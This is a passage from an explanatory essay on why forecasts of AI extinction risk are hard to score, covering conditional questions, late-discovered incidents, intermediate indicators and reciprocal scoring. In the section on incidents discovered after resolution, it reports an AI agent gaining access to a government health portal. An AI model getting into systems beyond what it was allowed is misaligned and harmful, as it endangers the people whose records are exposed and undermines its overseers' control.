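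### Conditional forecasts

The same limit applies to every conditional forecast, such as "if governments require licences for large models, what is the chance of a serious incident?", because it can be scored only if the condition occurs. If each condition has a 10% chance of occurring, 100 conditional questions will yield about ten scores. Detecting the .02 difference in Brier score from the earlier example, which took 357 scored questions, would then take about 3,600 conditional ones. Forecasts that depend on drastic policies will rarely be scored, because such policies are unlikely to be adopted.

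Accurate conditional forecasts can also mislead people about cause and effect. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of mask mandates in a pandemic. Governments are more likely to impose them when many people are dying, so a forecaster convinced that masks save lives may still predict more deaths with a mandate than without one.

A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose AI development is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. The chance of a disaster is 10% in the dangerous case and 1% in the safe one, and regulation halves both. If governments regulate in 80% of dangerous cases and 20% of safe ones, the chance of a disaster is 4.1% with regulation and 2.8% without it. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would report those two probabilities, and a careless reader would conclude that regulation makes disaster more likely.

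Karger, Monrad and colleagues propose asking forecasters to assume that the policy takes effect immediately and that nothing else changes. This removes the confusion, but governments rarely act that way, so the question is even less likely to be scored.

### Incidents discovered after resolution

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian Medicare portal, but the incident became public only in September. If a forecasting question had asked whether an AI agent would get into a government health system by the end of June, a judge ruling in July could have resolved it No in good faith.

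Incidents discovered after a question is resolved can change its answer from No to Yes, but late discoveries seldom change a Yes to a No. Until those incidents are discovered, the scores favour whoever gave the lower probability. If 20% of systems have an incident but only 60% of incidents are discovered before the judge rules, the recorded frequency is 12%, and a forecaster who says 12% will score better than one who correctly says 20%. Early resolutions of questions with deadlines usually have the opposite effect, favouring whoever expected the event.

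In the ten-question set, one such correction would nearly erase A's lead. Question 8 resolved No, so A's forecast of 30% scored .27 better than B's 60%. If someone later discovered that the event had happened, B would score .33 better on that question, and A's lead in mean score would fall from .065 to .005.

Question designers can ask whether an AI incident will become public by a certain date. Judges can resolve that question, but it partly tests whether forecasters can predict disclosure. The alternative is to ask whether an incident will occur by the deadline and resolve the question a year later. That works if most incidents become public within a year, which is hard to check because nobody can count the ones that stay hidden.

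### Intermediate events

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends holding frequent tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away and giving more weight to forecasters who do well, but it calls extending this approach to long horizons an open problem. For extinction risk, the difficulty is finding nearer-term events that are closely enough related to it.

McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about events that would change their estimates of the risk of extinction from AI, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated the probability of each event and how much it would change their view. The most informative question, about AI causing large-scale deaths and the authorities responding ineffectively, would resolve about 6% of their uncertainty about extinction. The most informative of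 ten popular questions from forecasting platforms would resolve 0.28%. Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the platforms (p = .025).

Even 6% is a high figure for a single question. On a squared-error scale, the share of uncertainty that an event resolves is

c(1 − c)(u₁ − u₀)² / [u(1 − u)],

where c is the event's probability, u is the current probability of extinction, and u₁ and u₀ are its values if the event does or does not happen. Suppose u is 1%, c is 10%, and the event would raise the probability of extinction to 4%. Such an event would be alarming, but the question resolves only 1% of the uncertainty, mostly because the event will probably not happen.

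These percentages measure how much eight people expect to change their minds. Whether those changes would be justified depends on the link between the event and extinction, which no intermediate question tests. The two groups may also draw different conclusions from the same outcome. Superforecasters found questions about concrete harms the most informative, while experts also gave weight to whether developers had aligned advanced systems with human intentions.

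Another obstacle is that the camps may agree about the near future. Karger and colleagues found that the strongest proponents of AI risk gave extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. A passage quoted by one reader of the institute's announcement describes "surprisingly high levels of agreement" between the most and least concerned forecasters on 45 shorter-run indicators. Questions on which the camps agree cannot show which camp forecasts better, however many are scored. In a follow-up study, the institute asked 22 people from groups that put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and 0.12% to look for questions due by 2030 whose answers would most change their beliefs.

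### Short-term accuracy as a guide

If good judgment carries over from short-term questions to long-term ones, the most accurate short-term forecasters should also have the best estimates of extinction risk. However, the Forecasting Research Institute found near-zero correlations between short-term accuracy and estimates of extinction risk in the 2022 tournament, so these results don't indicate whether higher or lower estimates are better.

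These results do not rule out a link between forecasting skill and risk estimates either. If the observed correlation were exactly zero, its 95% interval would run from about −.3 to +.3, including the earlier allowance for luck in the accuracy scores. Skilled forecasters could therefore be moderately more or less worried than others. The true uncertainty is greater, because this interval accounts for the choice of participants but not the choice of questions.

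Using only the resolved AI questions, which seem more relevant, could be misleading. AI progress was faster than expected, which favoured everyone who had predicted fast progress, and McCaslin and colleagues' interviews suggested that such people also tend to see more risk. A correlation between accuracy and concern might then reflect a shared expectation of fast progress, which happened to be right about benchmarks but does not show that someone is right about what capable systems will do.

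Singling out successful forecasters by name provides even weaker evidence. A reader of the announcement observed that the forecasting group Samotsvety and Metaculus, which both had strong results in an annual contest, gave higher AI risk estimates than the average superforecaster. The reader conceded that the sample was tiny and open to confirmation bias.

### Predicting other people's forecasts

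Reciprocal scoring uses other people's forecasts in place of the missing outcome. The organiser splits forecasters into independent groups and scores each person by how close their forecast is to another group's median. If each forecaster expects the other group to study the question carefully, their own best estimate is also a good prediction of that group's median. The organiser can pay people immediately, even for questions that will never resolve. Karger, Monrad and colleagues used the method during the pandemic to rank 13 policy options by their effect on COVID-19 deaths.

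The researchers also tested the method where outcomes were available. In June 2021, 1,284 online participants forecast ten quantities less than a month ahead, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. The researchers randomly assigned them to be scored against the outcomes, scored against a superforecaster panel's forecasts, or not scored. The table gives median errors in standard deviations of the unscored group, where lower is better.

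| Measure | Outcome scoring | Reciprocal scoring | No scoring | p-value, outcome against reciprocal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle forecast only | −.53 | −.52 | −.34 | .40 |
| Five points of the distribution | −.61 | −.51 | −.32 | .03 |

Reciprocal scoring clearly improved on no scoring, but the p-value of .40 does not show that it matches outcome scoring. Mean error on the first measure was .06 lower with outcome scoring than with reciprocal scoring, with a 90% interval from −.05 to +.17. Outcome scoring reduced mean error by only .18 compared with no scoring, so reciprocal scoring could lose much of that benefit. The interval also does not account for everyone having answered the same ten questions.

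*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) objects that the experiment did not quite test the method, because participants predicted the forecasts of a separate panel of known experts instead of one another's. The organisers paid that panel for accuracy against real outcomes, so participants had good reason to expect its forecasts to be close to the truth, whereas no panel has an equivalent record on extinction.

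Karger, Monrad and colleagues acknowledge that forecasters can agree on a poor answer. In their example, three people earn a prize for giving the same estimate of pandemic deaths over the next century. They could all say zero, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling, and in each case nobody would gain by changing their answer alone. If everyone knows that at least one of them will do the modelling regardless, only 500 million is stable. The argument also requires everyone to expect careful work to lead to the same conclusion. On AI extinction, however, experts and superforecasters still disagreed widely after four months of debate.

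The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, so someone asked to predict it should answer 0.38% even if they believe the risk is 3%. The reciprocal score therefore measures knowledge of other people's opinions. In the tournament, the participants who were best at predicting others gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction. Karger and colleagues also found that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated other people's forecasts. If people tend to assume that others think as they do, those near the median will predict it best whether or not it is right.

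A related design is a prediction market that pays traders without waiting for an outcome. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes ending the market at random after one of the forecasts and paying all but a few traders by how closely their predictions match the last one. The last trader has seen every earlier forecast and so has the most information, which gives the others a reason to reveal what they know. But if no trader has evidence that distinguishes a 0.38% risk from a 3% risk, the final price will not provide any.
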